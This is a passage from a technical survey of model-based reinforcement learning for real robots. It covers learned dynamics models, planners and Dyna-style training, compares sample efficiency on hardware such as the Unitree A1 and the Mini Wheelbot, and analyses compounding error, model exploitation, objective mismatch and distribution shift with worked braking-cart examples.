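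In model predictive control, the robot carries out one action, measures its new state and plans again. This corrects small position errors before they build up, but it doesn't correct a wrong braking rate in time. The model's predictions are correct while the cart coasts, so the error appears only once the cart brakes. If the brake slows the cart at 1.8 m/s² instead of 2.0, the cart needs 0.28 m to stop, and the best plan above leaves it 0.26 m.

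Planning also takes time. El Asri, Laiche and colleagues (2025), in *RT-HCP*, point out that more sampling rounds and more sequences per round improve the plan and delay it. A planner with 5 rounds of 400 sequences and a horizon of 25 makes 50,000 one-step predictions per action, or 2.5 million a second for a robot that needs 50 actions a second. If the computation takes longer than one control period, the robot has gaps with no new command. El Asri and colleagues fill the gaps by storing several actions from each plan and playing them while the next plan is in preparation. The smallest number that suffices is

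$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{T}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor + 1$$

for a computing time $T$ and a control period $\Delta t$. With 70 ms of computing and a 20 ms period, $d$ is 4, and a cart at 1.0 m/s covers 8 cm on each batch of stored actions. That is more than the 5 cm it had to spare when it braked at once from 0.30 m. El Asri and colleagues reduce the delay further by starting the search from the suggestions of a learned policy and by planning fewer steps ahead, with a learned estimate of the return covering what comes after. They tested the result on a real Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that has to swing a hanging rod upright and balance it.

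### Training a policy on short rollouts

Dyna-style methods do most of their computing before the robot needs an action. Richard Sutton proposed the original scheme around 1990. The learner acts, updates its model with what happened, and trains on extra transitions generated by the model before it acts again. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports a maze experiment in which Dyna needed 62,000 steps of experience, while Q-learning, a basic model-free method, needed 531,000. Dyna also did about six times as much computation.

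Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues published in 2019, applies the idea to continuous control. It builds on *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a model-free algorithm that trains an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, a network that estimates the return after an action. MBPO stores every real transition and periodically refits its model, a probabilistic ensemble. It then runs the current policy in the model for a few steps from randomly chosen stored states, and trains the actor and critic on a mixture of real and predicted transitions.

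Predictions soon make up most of the data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's own version, described in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), has an ensemble of seven networks, refits them every 250 real steps, and generates 400 one-step rollouts for each real step. At 20 steps a second, a minute on the robot would yield 1,200 real transitions and 480,000 predicted ones. Predicted transitions make up 95% of each training batch.

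The rollouts are short because prediction errors compound. A one-step rollout from a state the cart actually visited contains only one step's worth of error, however long the task is. But the critic then has to estimate the value of everything after that step, and it learns mainly from the model's output.

### Training inside latent rollouts

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) ran Dreamer on four real robots. One process controls the robot with the current policy and stores the sensor data. Meanwhile, a second process fits the world model to stored sequences. It converts moments from those sequences into latent states, rolls the policy forward 16 steps in the model from each, and uses the rollouts to train an actor and a critic. The model doesn't need to produce images for this, so one graphics processor can handle batches of about 16,000.

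Sixteen steps cover 0.8 s for a walking robot that acts 20 times a second, and 8 s for an arm that acts twice a second. The critic estimates what comes later. Its training target, the *λ-return*, blends predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates $v$:

$$G_t^\lambda = \hat r_t + \gamma\lambda\, G_{t+1}^\lambda + \gamma(1-\lambda)\, v(\hat s_{t+1}), \qquad G_H^\lambda = v(\hat s_H)$$

The target uses one predicted reward and then relies on the critic when $\lambda = 0$, and uses the predicted rewards through the end of the rollout when $\lambda = 1$. The actor learns to raise these returns. Wu and colleagues stop its training signal from reaching the world model, because training could otherwise also raise the returns by making the model's predictions more optimistic.

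The methods differ in what the robot must run after training. A planner uses the model for every decision. If someone moves the wall, an engineer can change one number in the score and the next plan will take it into account, but the model has to run fast enough, and its errors directly affect the robot's actions. An MBPO policy runs without the model. It computes each action in a single pass through a small network, which suits fast robots, but it produces no plan to inspect, and a new limit usually requires more training unless the limit was one of the policy's inputs. Dreamer's policy takes the latent state as input, so the robot must still run the parts of the world model that compute that state, although it no longer needs rollouts.

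### What theory and early experiments suggest

Theory gives a fairly weak reason to expect a saving. Take a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and a learner that can sample the result of any action in any state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the number of samples that any method needs, in the worst case, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, next to a bound for a hard example with plain Q-learning:

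$$\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the second bound is 20 times larger. But a variance-reduction technique removes the difference, so model-free learning isn't inherently wasteful. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that model-based methods often achieve the best possible bound but require more memory and computation. These results apply to problems with a finite number of states, whereas a robot's joint angles are continuous.

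The best-known early experiments showed larger savings, mostly in simulation. In 2011, Deisenroth and Rasmussen reported that PILCO, which combines a Gaussian process with analytic gradients, learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from about 17.5 seconds of motion. They compared this with published figures for other learners. In 2018, Chua and colleagues introduced PETS, which plans with the cross-entropy method in a probabilistic ensemble. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, they reported that PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO, a model-free method that discards its data after each update. Janner and colleagues reported that MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps with a simulated four-legged robot as SAC did after 3 million.

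DayDreamer compared Dreamer, a model-based method, with SAC, a model-free one, on the same robot. Wu and colleagues started a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, on its back. With Dreamer, it learned to roll over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. With SAC and a similar amount of training, it learned to roll over but never stood up, and people had to free it when its legs locked. After the hour of training with Dreamer, Wu and colleagues began pushing the robot with a pole. Within 10 more minutes, it learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. The learning curve comes from a single run.

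They also trained an arm to move balls between two bins from camera images. After 8 hours, Dreamer picked 2.5 objects a minute, close to the rate of people controlling the arm with a joystick. Two model-free methods, PPO and Rainbow, learned only to grasp a ball and drop it back in the same bin.

### Eleven minutes on the Mini Wheelbot

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) of the Aachen group taught a one-wheeled robot to race round a fixed track without a physics simulator in the training loop. This is the model-based result with the shortest training time on recent hardware.

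*The Mini Wheelbot* (Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe, 2025) describes a robot that is 13 cm tall, weighs 0.69 kg and balances on a driving wheel. A second wheel at the top speeds up or slows down to stop it tipping sideways. The robot has no steering motor and turns through gyroscopic effects and friction under the driving wheel. Simulators reproduce this friction badly. The robot can also stand up by itself after a fall, so nobody has to reset it.

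The policy receives the robot's estimated physical state and the relative positions of the next 30 points on the track, and sets the motor torques directly. The reward favours speed along the track and penalises straying from the centreline, crashing and leaving the track. The dynamics model is a probabilistic ensemble that predicts only the robot's own motion, while software computes the track's position from its known shape. Because the onboard state estimates contain errors, Subhasish and colleagues gave the model a short history of estimates and motor commands instead of a single state.

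Training began with one minute of data from a person driving the robot round the track by joystick, through an existing controller. After that, the robot drove itself and sent its recordings to a computing cluster, which refitted the model, trained the policy on many parallel rollouts, and returned a new policy for the next round. The rollout method, Infoprop, stops a rollout early when the model becomes too uncertain.

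The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience. By seven to eight minutes it was driving several laps in a run, with some wobbling in tight curves. It reached its best performance after 11 minutes, with an average speed of 0.5 m/s and a top speed of 0.97 m/s. The existing controller averaged 0.15 m/s with a top speed of 0.33 m/s, and completed less than a third as many laps. The learned policy also stayed closer to the centreline, and it took fast corners in a controlled slide that would be hard to model in a physics simulator.

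Subhasish and colleagues describe one training run, so the 11-minute figure has no error bar. The learned policy beat a neural network that imitates a nonlinear model predictive controller. Hose and colleagues had written down the robot's equations of motion, fitted their parameters to recordings, and built a planner on them. Solving for each action online was too slow, so they trained the network to copy the planner. They designed it to follow a user's commands for speed and direction. Nobody had designed a racing controller for this robot before, so the threefold gain in speed shows that the learned policy is good at racing but is little evidence of how it would compare with a purpose-built racing controller. Subhasish and colleagues report no results for a model-free learner or a simulator-trained policy on the same track.

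The experiment still relied partly on hand-written physics, since the controller that supplied the first minute of data came from those equations. The 11 minutes also count only the time the robot was moving. Subhasish and colleagues say that the cluster kept training time comparable to data collection time, whereas training took up most of the time in earlier tests of the same method. A group with a single workstation would presumably need the same 11 minutes of driving, but the whole experiment would take much longer.

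### Model-free learning on real robots

Two months after DayDreamer appeared, a model-free method taught the same type of robot to walk in a third of the time. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022, *A Walk in the Park*) trained an A1 from scratch in about 20 minutes, using fewer than 20,000 samples, each a twentieth of a second long. By their count, DayDreamer used 72,000 samples and took one hour. They repeated their run four times on flat ground, then trained the robot on a memory foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

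Their algorithm is a modified SAC that updates its critic 20 times for each real sample instead of once, with extra regularisation to keep the critic stable. In simulation, even plain SAC reached the target speed after roughly 30,000 samples when it made 20 updates per sample. Model-based methods also make many more updates per sample. MBPO makes 20 per real step where standard SAC makes one, so in the older comparisons, part of the saving credited to the model may come from the extra updates.

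The two A1 experiments had different tasks. Wu and colleagues started the robot on its back and made it learn to get up. Smith and colleagues used an existing policy to stand the robot up after each fall, and limited each joint to a narrow range around a sensible standing pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without that limit. They had also tuned the design in a simulator, so their 20-minute figure leaves out much of the preparation. That preparation was still modest, and the training ran on a laptop.

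People can also supply some of the missing information. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a model-free system that learns from camera images, 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and corrections from a person who takes over the controls when the policy goes wrong. It learned tasks such as fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, with near-perfect success on almost all of them after 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training. Those training times don't account for the supervisor's work.

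A policy trained in simulation uses no robot time for training, and no method that learns from the robot can use less. Smith and colleagues cite a group that taught a four-legged ANYmal to walk in 20 minutes of computing, during which the simulator produced about 80 hours of experience. Another group trained an A1 on 1.2 billion simulated samples, equivalent to four and a half months of walking, and collected them in a day. Saving robot time is therefore a reason to use learned models mainly when there is no good simulator or when the alternatives also learn on hardware.

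Soft robots are one such case, because their flexible bodies are hard to simulate. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) reports that the smallest known number of hardware transitions for model-free learning of a goal-reaching task on a soft robot is 100,000, and that some runs never converge. A soft robot can also reuse a learned model for new tasks without collecting more data. Learned models can also reduce the number of samples needed for training in a simulator. *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (2025) describes a gradient method that needed fewer than 4 million samples, over ten times fewer than PPO, and produced policies that ran on a real robot. Collecting 4 million samples on a real robot at 20 a second would still take more than two days of continuous motion.

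### A comparison on the same arm

In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared model-based and model-free learning on one real arm. They added an action-conditioned video model to a HIL-SERL-type learner. The system slightly changes the actions in a recorded stretch of motion, and the video model generates the camera images those actions would have produced. A separate reward model labels the result as a success or a failure. The learner trains on both real and generated data, and gives the generated data less weight while the policy's uncertainty about which action to take is still high.

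| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, WorldSample | Minutes, HIL-SERL | Minutes, WorldSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 84% | 95% | 30 | 24 |
| Insertion | 63% | 95% | 60 | 30 |
| Sorting | 66% | 95% | 75 | 50 |
| Pick and place | 55% | 84% | 110 | 100 |
| Assembly | 10% | 42% | 140 | 120 |

Average robot time fell by 23%, from 83 to 64 minutes, while average success rose from 56% to 82%. So the video model improved the final policy more than it reduced robot time. Time fell by half for insertion, the largest saving, but by less than 15% for the two longest tasks. The baseline also did worse here than in the tests by Luo and colleagues. Those tests used different tasks and a different arm, but the weak baseline could still make the video model look more useful than it is.

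The same experiment also tested WMPO, a method that relies more heavily on predicted rollouts, starting from the same adapted video model. It reached 69% success and took 547 minutes on average. Xue and colleagues blame the quality of the generated data, especially for insertion and assembly, where contact matters most. The robot's own attempts were also essential for the video model. Fitting it to those attempts, including failures and recoveries, raised image fidelity by about 19 decibels over fitting it to human demonstrations alone.

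### Where predicted data made learning worse

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested whether MBPO's advantage over SAC holds on new tasks. They reproduced the advantage on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the benchmark on which MBPO had become known. They then ran the same code with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar simulated bodies and the same physics engine. MBPO did worse than SAC on most of them, and on six it never did better than a policy with random weights. ALM, another Dyna-style method, failed in the same way.

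MBPO is SAC plus predicted data, and SAC learned these tasks, so the predicted data must have caused MBPO's failures. On one task, getting a humanoid to stand, even a small share of predicted data ruined the policy. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no errors. With this change, MBPO improved where it had failed, but on four of six tasks it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC.

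A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced much of the trouble to two details of how MBPO fits its model. First, one network predicts the state and the reward together. If the numbers describing the state are much larger than the reward, errors in the reward barely affect the training loss, and the network learns to predict a reward near zero. Since 95% of the critic's training data comes from the model, the critic learns to expect almost no reward from any action, which leaves the policy with no useful signal for improvement. Second, the network predicts the change in state instead of the next state. This is standard practice, but on these tasks it made the model's predictions much more uncertain.

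Rescaling the states and rewards separately and predicting the next state directly fixed most of the problem. The corrected method beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed outright, by the later paper's count, and it kept MBPO's lead on Gym. It still failed on two tasks with a hopping robot. On one of them, removing a contact sensor whose signal jumps abruptly let the method match SAC, which suggests that the ensemble's Gaussian predictions fit sudden contact poorly.

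The follow-up weakens the first paper's claim that the gap is fundamental. But the fault went unnoticed for years in a widely used method. Two descendants of MBPO that filter or reject uncertain predictions, one of them from the Aachen group, also failed on the standing humanoid until they received the same fix. A roboticist who changes robots, or only the units of the reward, therefore can't assume that the method will save as much robot time as before. Comparing predicted with recorded rewards, separately from the states, would have exposed the reward fault before the robot moved.

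These results also do not cover every method that trains on predictions. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil themselves credit DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, with state-of-the-art sample efficiency on the Control Suite.

### From fewer trials to fewer failures

The safety argument for needing fewer trials is that each trial is a chance to fall or hit something. If a learner makes $N$ trials and each fails with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is

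$$\mathbb{E}[F] = N p$$

At a failure rate of 2%, 1,000 trials lead to 20 failures on average and 50 trials lead to one. But if the learner that needs 50 trials fails in 40% of them, it also has 20 failures. In general, the faster learner has fewer failures only if its failure rate is less than $N_{\text{slow}}/N_{\text{fast}}$ times that of the slower one. If it needs one-twentieth as many trials, its failure rate can be almost 20 times as high before it loses this advantage. Xue and colleagues' experiment saved only 23% of the time, so if trials fell in proportion, a failure rate about 30% higher would cancel the benefit.

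The failure rate also changes during training. Suppose two learners both start at 40%, and the rate halves every 200 trials for one and every 10 trials for the other. The slow learner fails about 112 times over 1,000 trials, and the fast one fails about 6 times over 50 trials. Failures fall by almost the same factor as trials because both learners pass through the same stages at different speeds. A model-based learner may pass through different stages from a model-free one. For example, a planner that searches for the highest predicted return can send the cart towards the wall at full speed in its first trial, while a model-free learner is still making small random movements.

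Failures also differ in severity. At its top speed of 0.97 m/s, the Mini Wheelbot has nearly nine times as much kinetic energy of forward motion as it had at the old controller's top speed. This hardly matters for a 0.69 kg robot that can pick itself up, but the same ratio would matter for a delivery robot.

The experiments on real robots give little data for this calculation. Wu and colleagues mark the A1's falls on a learning curve but don't give a total. Subhasish and colleagues don't say how often the Wheelbot crashed. Xue and colleagues report success rates, but an arm that fails to insert a peg may not have damaged anything. There is good evidence that learned models can save robot time on some tasks, but the claim that saving that time also reduces harmful failures is mostly inference.

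After training, the number of trials in the formula becomes the number of jobs the robot does. A policy that fails in 1% of 10,000 deliveries fails 100 times, so it matters little whether it failed once or 20 times while learning. The final failure rate matters more, but a short training run gives little evidence about it. Fifty trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 6%. Ruling out rates above 0.3% takes about 1,000 trials without a failure, so a robot that learned in 50 trials would need many more to show that it is safe.

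## How learned models go wrong

A robot that has learned from few trials has to rely on its model in situations it has rarely encountered. Researchers describe four ways this fails: compounding error, model exploitation, objective mismatch and distribution shift. These failures often occur together, but engineers can check for each with a different measurement.

### Compounding error

After the first step of a rollout, the model predicts each state from its own previous prediction instead of a measurement. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on quadrotor control, points out that errors in earlier predictions shift the states the model predicts from, so small errors can grow into large ones.

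A short derivation shows how fast they can grow. Let $f$ be the model, $F$ the real system, and $e_k$ the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_k$ and the true state $s_k$ after $k$ steps. Two numbers control the growth. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct starting state. The second, $L$, is the largest factor by which the real system can stretch the difference between two states in one step. Then

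$$
\begin{aligned}
e_{k+1} &= \| f(\hat s_k, a_k) - F(s_k, a_k) \| \\
&\le \| f(\hat s_k, a_k) - F(\hat s_k, a_k) \| + \| F(\hat s_k, a_k) - F(s_k, a_k) \| \\
&\le \varepsilon + L\, e_k
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle line compares both outcomes with what the real system would do from the predicted state. Its first term is a fresh one-step error, and its second is the old error after the real system has stretched or shrunk it. A rollout starts from a measured state, so $e_0 = 0$, and repeated substitution gives

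$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{k-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $k\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the bound in this form for latent states, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a version for models that predict probabilities.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 20 steps, the bound is 0.20 for $L = 1.0$ and 0.57 for $L = 1.1$. After 50 steps, the bounds are 0.50 and 11.6. If $L$ is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.10, however long the rollout is. The robot's physics therefore matters as much as the quality of the model. $L$ is low for a heavily damped arm that settles wherever its motors hold it, and high for a balancing robot, because a small difference in tilt soon becomes a large one. The cart's speed falls between the two. A braking rate that is wrong by 0.1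 m/s² adds an error of 0.01 m/s in each 0.1 s step, and nothing amplifies it, so the predicted speed is wrong by 0.05 m/s after five steps.

The bound describes the worst case, and real errors partly cancel. But it assumes that $\varepsilon$ holds in every state the rollout visits, including those the model reaches only by mistake. Engineers usually measure $\varepsilon$ on recorded states, so their figure may be too low for a rollout that has drifted away from those states.

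When errors compound, prediction error rises with the length of the rollout. *BeJEPA* (2026) reports that, on data from a humanoid robot, the predicted position and heading stayed close to the measured ones for about eight steps (160 ms) and later drifted substantially.

The training method strongly affects how quickly a model's errors grow. The usual method, *teacher forcing*, supplies the true state before every prediction, so errors don't carry over from one step to the next during training. The alternative is to train on rollouts, where each prediction builds on the previous one. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Dynamics Modeling and Robust Control for Tendon-Driven Continuum Robots*, compared the two methods on a real 77 cm flexible arm, which nine motors bend by pulling on tendons. Both models started with errors of about 1 mm. The teacher-forced model then diverged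 rapidly, while the best model trained on rollouts stayed within 25 mm on average over two and a half minutes without any new measurements.

A model that does better in one-step tests can do worse over many steps. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt a published dynamics model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using a small dataset that appears to come from a simulator. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the teacher-forced version had 5.9 times the error of the version trained on rollouts, and was less accurate than a constant guess of the average state. At one step, the teacher-forced version was slightly better, though not consistently across episodes. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, also improved long predictions by training on multi-step stretches of motion. Their tests included recordings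 from the Mini Wheelbot.

Replanning limits the damage because each new measurement resets $e_k$ to zero. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) measures how much this helps. With 30-step rollouts, a planner that saw only the first camera image and then worked from its own predictions succeeded in 36% of episodes. Replanning from a new image at every step raised this to 52%. With five-step rollouts, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30%. Compounding error was therefore only part of the problem, and short rollouts also hurt performance when the goal lies beyond them.

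### Model exploitation

Because a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, it tends to pick one whose return the model overestimates. Write the predicted return of plan $i$ as its real return $J_i$ plus an error $u_i$ that averages zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i\,(J_i + u_i)\big] \ge \max_i J_i$$

Suppose 100 plans would each earn a return of 10 on the real robot, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the planner chooses the plan with the highest prediction, which is typically about 12.5, so the plan earns about 2.5 less than predicted. Searching more plans increases the shortfall, which is about 3.2 with 1,000 plans. Errors for similar plans usually resemble each other, which makes the shortfall smaller but does not eliminate it.

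Pessimistic and optimistic errors also have unequal consequences. Two of the three straight-line fits to the cart's braking tests predicted decelerations of 1.3 and 3.1 m/s² for a stop from 1.0 m/s, where the true value is 2.0. A cart that relies on the first fit starts braking 0.38 m from the wall and stops 13 cm short of it. A cart that relies on the second starts braking at 0.16 m and hits the wall at 0.6 m/s. Pessimistic errors also tend to last, because the planner avoids the affected actions and the robot never collects the data that would correct them. The robot does try actions with optimistic predictions, and it can learn from the result if it survives.

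Frauenknecht and colleagues express the problem as a limit on how far the real expected return $J(\pi)$ of a policy can fall below its predicted return $\hat J(\pi)$:

$$J(\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi) - C$$

$$C \propto m \sum_{t=0}^{T} (t+1)\,\gamma^t, \qquad m = \sup_{\mathcal{E}}\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat p,\, p)$$

The terms in the second line are as follows:

- $p$ and $\hat p$ are the real and the predicted distributions over the next state.
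- $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of states and actions in which the robot uses the model, and $\sup$ picks out the worst mismatch anywhere in that set, $m$.
- The factor $t+1$ counts the mismatches from the start of the rollout to step $t$, because an early error affects every later reward.
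- The sum adds the effect on each reward up to the horizon $T$, with the discount factor $\gamma$ giving less weight to later ones.

The factor $t+1$ makes the gap rise roughly with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this a major issue in model learning. With $m = 0.01$ and no discounting, the right-hand side is 0.66 for $T = 10$ and 2.31 for $T = 20$.

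The second line is a proportionality, so an engineer can't use it to calculate a safety margin in metres or reward. Total variation distance can also be large when the physical error is small. If the cart's braking rate varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and the model's average is wrong by the same amount, the total variation distance for one step is already 0.38, although the error moves the stopping point by only 12 mm. The bound is more useful as a guide to what engineers can change. They can shorten $T$, at the risk of short-sighted plans, or reduce $\mathcal{E}$ by ending rollouts where the model is uncertain.

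Learned models probably can't avoid this problem completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a model rating policy A above policy B when B is actually better. It proves that such a pair always exists when a robot can choose from a continuous range of policies, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or rates them all the same. The proof covers systems with finitely many states, and it doesn't show that a learner will find the pair or that the difference between the two policies will be large.

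The same paper therefore also works out when large reversals are impossible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\delta$ be the worst total variation distance between model and reality, and call a reversal large if both the predicted and the real difference exceed $\Delta$. None can occur if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\Delta) + \sqrt{(1-\Delta)^2 + 4\Delta/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the left side is 20, which is also the highest possible return. Ruling out reversals larger than 1 then requires $\delta$ to be at most 0.0028. Few robot models could meet that bound everywhere, so the guarantee is unattainable for most practical horizons.

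Engineers can recognise exploitation by comparing the model's error on actions the planner chose with its error on recorded actions. *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026) divides the error on planned actions by the error on recorded ones. A ratio well above 1 means the search has found places where the model is unusually inaccurate. A predicted return that keeps exceeding the real one is another sign.

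In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid inside a video-based world model. The task was to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, but the policy exploited errors in the model. In one rollout, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and an "invisible force" pulled the box towards it. The team ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model on the recordings. They needed seven rounds, which added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. A policy trained in the corrected model then lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot.

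Better search cannot repair such a model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a similar fault in a simulated task, where the model predicted that a cube would attach to an arm that had missed it. After each model had learned from the planner's failures, success on the harder version of the task rose from 83% to 89% with one world model and from 67% to 85% with another. Engineers can also restrict the search. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) samples only actions close to those of an existing policy, because implausible actions take the model away from its training data. This reduces exploitation of the model's errors but doesn't eliminate it.

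### Objective mismatch

Training usually optimizes a model for accurate predictions, but a more accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions by the robot. Suppose a cart's true braking rate is 2.0 m/s², and one model estimates it at 2.1 and another at 1.8. The first model has half the error, but a cart that uses it starts braking 0.238 m from the wall and hits it at 0.22 m/s. With the second model, the cart starts braking at 0.278 m and stops 2.8 cm short of the wall.

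In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem and measured it in simulation. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah. For each model, they compared the reward a planner earned using it against the probability it assigned to recorded transitions. Better predictions tended to go with higher rewards on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of states.

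They also used an optimiser to alter one cart-and-pole model so that it earned less reward without predicting less accurately. The optimiser changed only the last layer, about 1% of the network's parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the usual accuracy score improved slightly. The original and altered models produced similar plans except at one moment, when a small difference in prediction changed the outcome. The accuracy score averages over thousands of transitions, so a difference at one moment barely affects it.

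If an engineer tests several models on the task and the one with the lowest prediction error does not perform best, prediction error is the wrong criterion for choosing between them. The same mismatch can occur within a single training run. Lambert and colleagues found that the planner's reward peaked far from the point in training where prediction error was lowest.

They proposed giving more weight to transitions close to the best path through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. In *Mismatched No More* (2021), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues trained the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the real expected return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch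 in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys and classifies such proposals.

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports a mismatch between one-step prediction accuracy and planning performance in LeWorldModel, which predicts latent states instead of images. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of the same model on TwoRoom, a simple navigation task. Versions with lower one-step error planned better for nearby goals, but for distant goals the version with the highest error did best and the one with the lowest did worst. The versions also differed in how many past images they received, which may explain the result.

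*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) replies that the fault lies in the planner's score, not in the model's predictions. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and the paper argues that the model already contained what the planner needed to reach the distant ones. An engineer who sees a robot plan badly should therefore check the score before collecting more data.

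A large difference in accuracy can still determine whether a policy works at all, even though small differences are a poor guide to which of two good models to use. Amigo and colleagues also trained policies entirely inside a smaller Dreamer-type world model, whose predicted images on the humanoid task were clearly less accurate than those of their large model. On each of their three real-robot tasks, these policies failed in all 10 attempts, while policies trained in the large model succeeded in 8 or 9.

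### Distribution shift

Data can stop matching the robot's situation because the robot's behaviour or the world has changed. The first shift is a normal part of learning. A better policy drives the cart faster, so the cart reaches speeds at which it has never braked. Lambert and colleagues observed that data collected during learning cluster around paths to the goal. When they trained a model only on such data, its errors on the rest of the state space soon grew.

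The standard remedy is to collect new data with each new policy and refit the model, as the Mini Wheelbot did. The model then has to be accurate only in the states the current policy visits. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis, argues that this narrow fit is tolerable for a single task in a stable world but becomes a serious weakness when the environment changes.

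The second kind of shift comes from outside the learning process, for example from a new load, a different floor, an unfamiliar object or a worn part. Return to the cart on a wet floor, and suppose this time that its brake still manages 1.5 m/s². The model learned 2.0 on a dry floor, so at 1.0 m/s the cart brakes 0.25 m from the wall. It reaches the wall at

$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2bd} = \sqrt{1.0^2 - 2 \times 1.5 \times 0.25} = 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

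To stop in time, it would have had to brake 0.33 m away.

Unlike an unfamiliar speed, the wet floor can be detected only from how the cart brakes. The model predicts that the cart will slow to 0.80 m/s after 0.1 s of braking, but the wheel sensors measure 0.85 m/s. If the braking rate normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the rate implied by this measurement is five standard deviations below the expected one. By then, the cart is 0.16 m from the wall and needs 0.24 m to stop. Braking briefly a metre from the wall would have revealed the same difference while the cart still had room to stop.

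Zou and colleagues measured a shift of the second kind on their flexible arm, whose friction and elasticity change over time. They trained models on three sets of recordings and tested each model on other data, including a path shape and a day missing from all three sets. The table gives the average error in the arm's predicted tip position after one step.

| Training data | Error on the training data | Test recordings from the five days | New path shape | New day |
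|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days, 708,000 steps | 1.27 mm | 1.43 mm | 1.48 mm | 1.32 mm |
| Random sample of the five days, 339,000 steps | 1.22 mm | 1.58 mm | 1.86 mm | 1.57 mm |
| Two days only, 337,000 steps | 0.79 mm | 2.18 mm | 4.66 mm | 3.67 mm |

The two-day model had the lowest error on its own training data but the highest on all other data. Its low training error is probably partly due to overfitting. But the random sample contained almost the same number of steps, so the larger errors on new data came from a lack of variety rather than too little data. A team that collects all its recordings in one good week could make the same mistake without noticing.

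A shift away from the training data doesn't always cause a failure. Zou and colleagues used their model to train a policy, then hung weights of 50 g and 100 g on the arm's tip, which the training data did not include. The arm still followed its path. Two conventional feedback controllers began to oscillate, and the team stopped one trial to protect the hardware. The dynamics model gives the learned policy a memory of recent motion, which may have helped it compensate for the extra weight.

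### What a model-free policy would have done

A model-free policy that had learned on the dry floor to start braking 0.25 m from the wall would also have hit it at 0.5 m/s. A policy trained in a simulator with braking rates from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s² would have started braking at 0.33 m and just avoided the wall. Wide randomisation can therefore protect a robot from a shift that would make a learned model with a single braking rate fail. However, the policy's output does not show how close the robot is to the edge of the training range.

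Model-free learning on the real robot also avoids errors along predicted rollouts, because it doesn't use predicted rollouts. But it can still favor actions whose value is overestimated. In methods such as SAC, the actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and those ratings can be too high.

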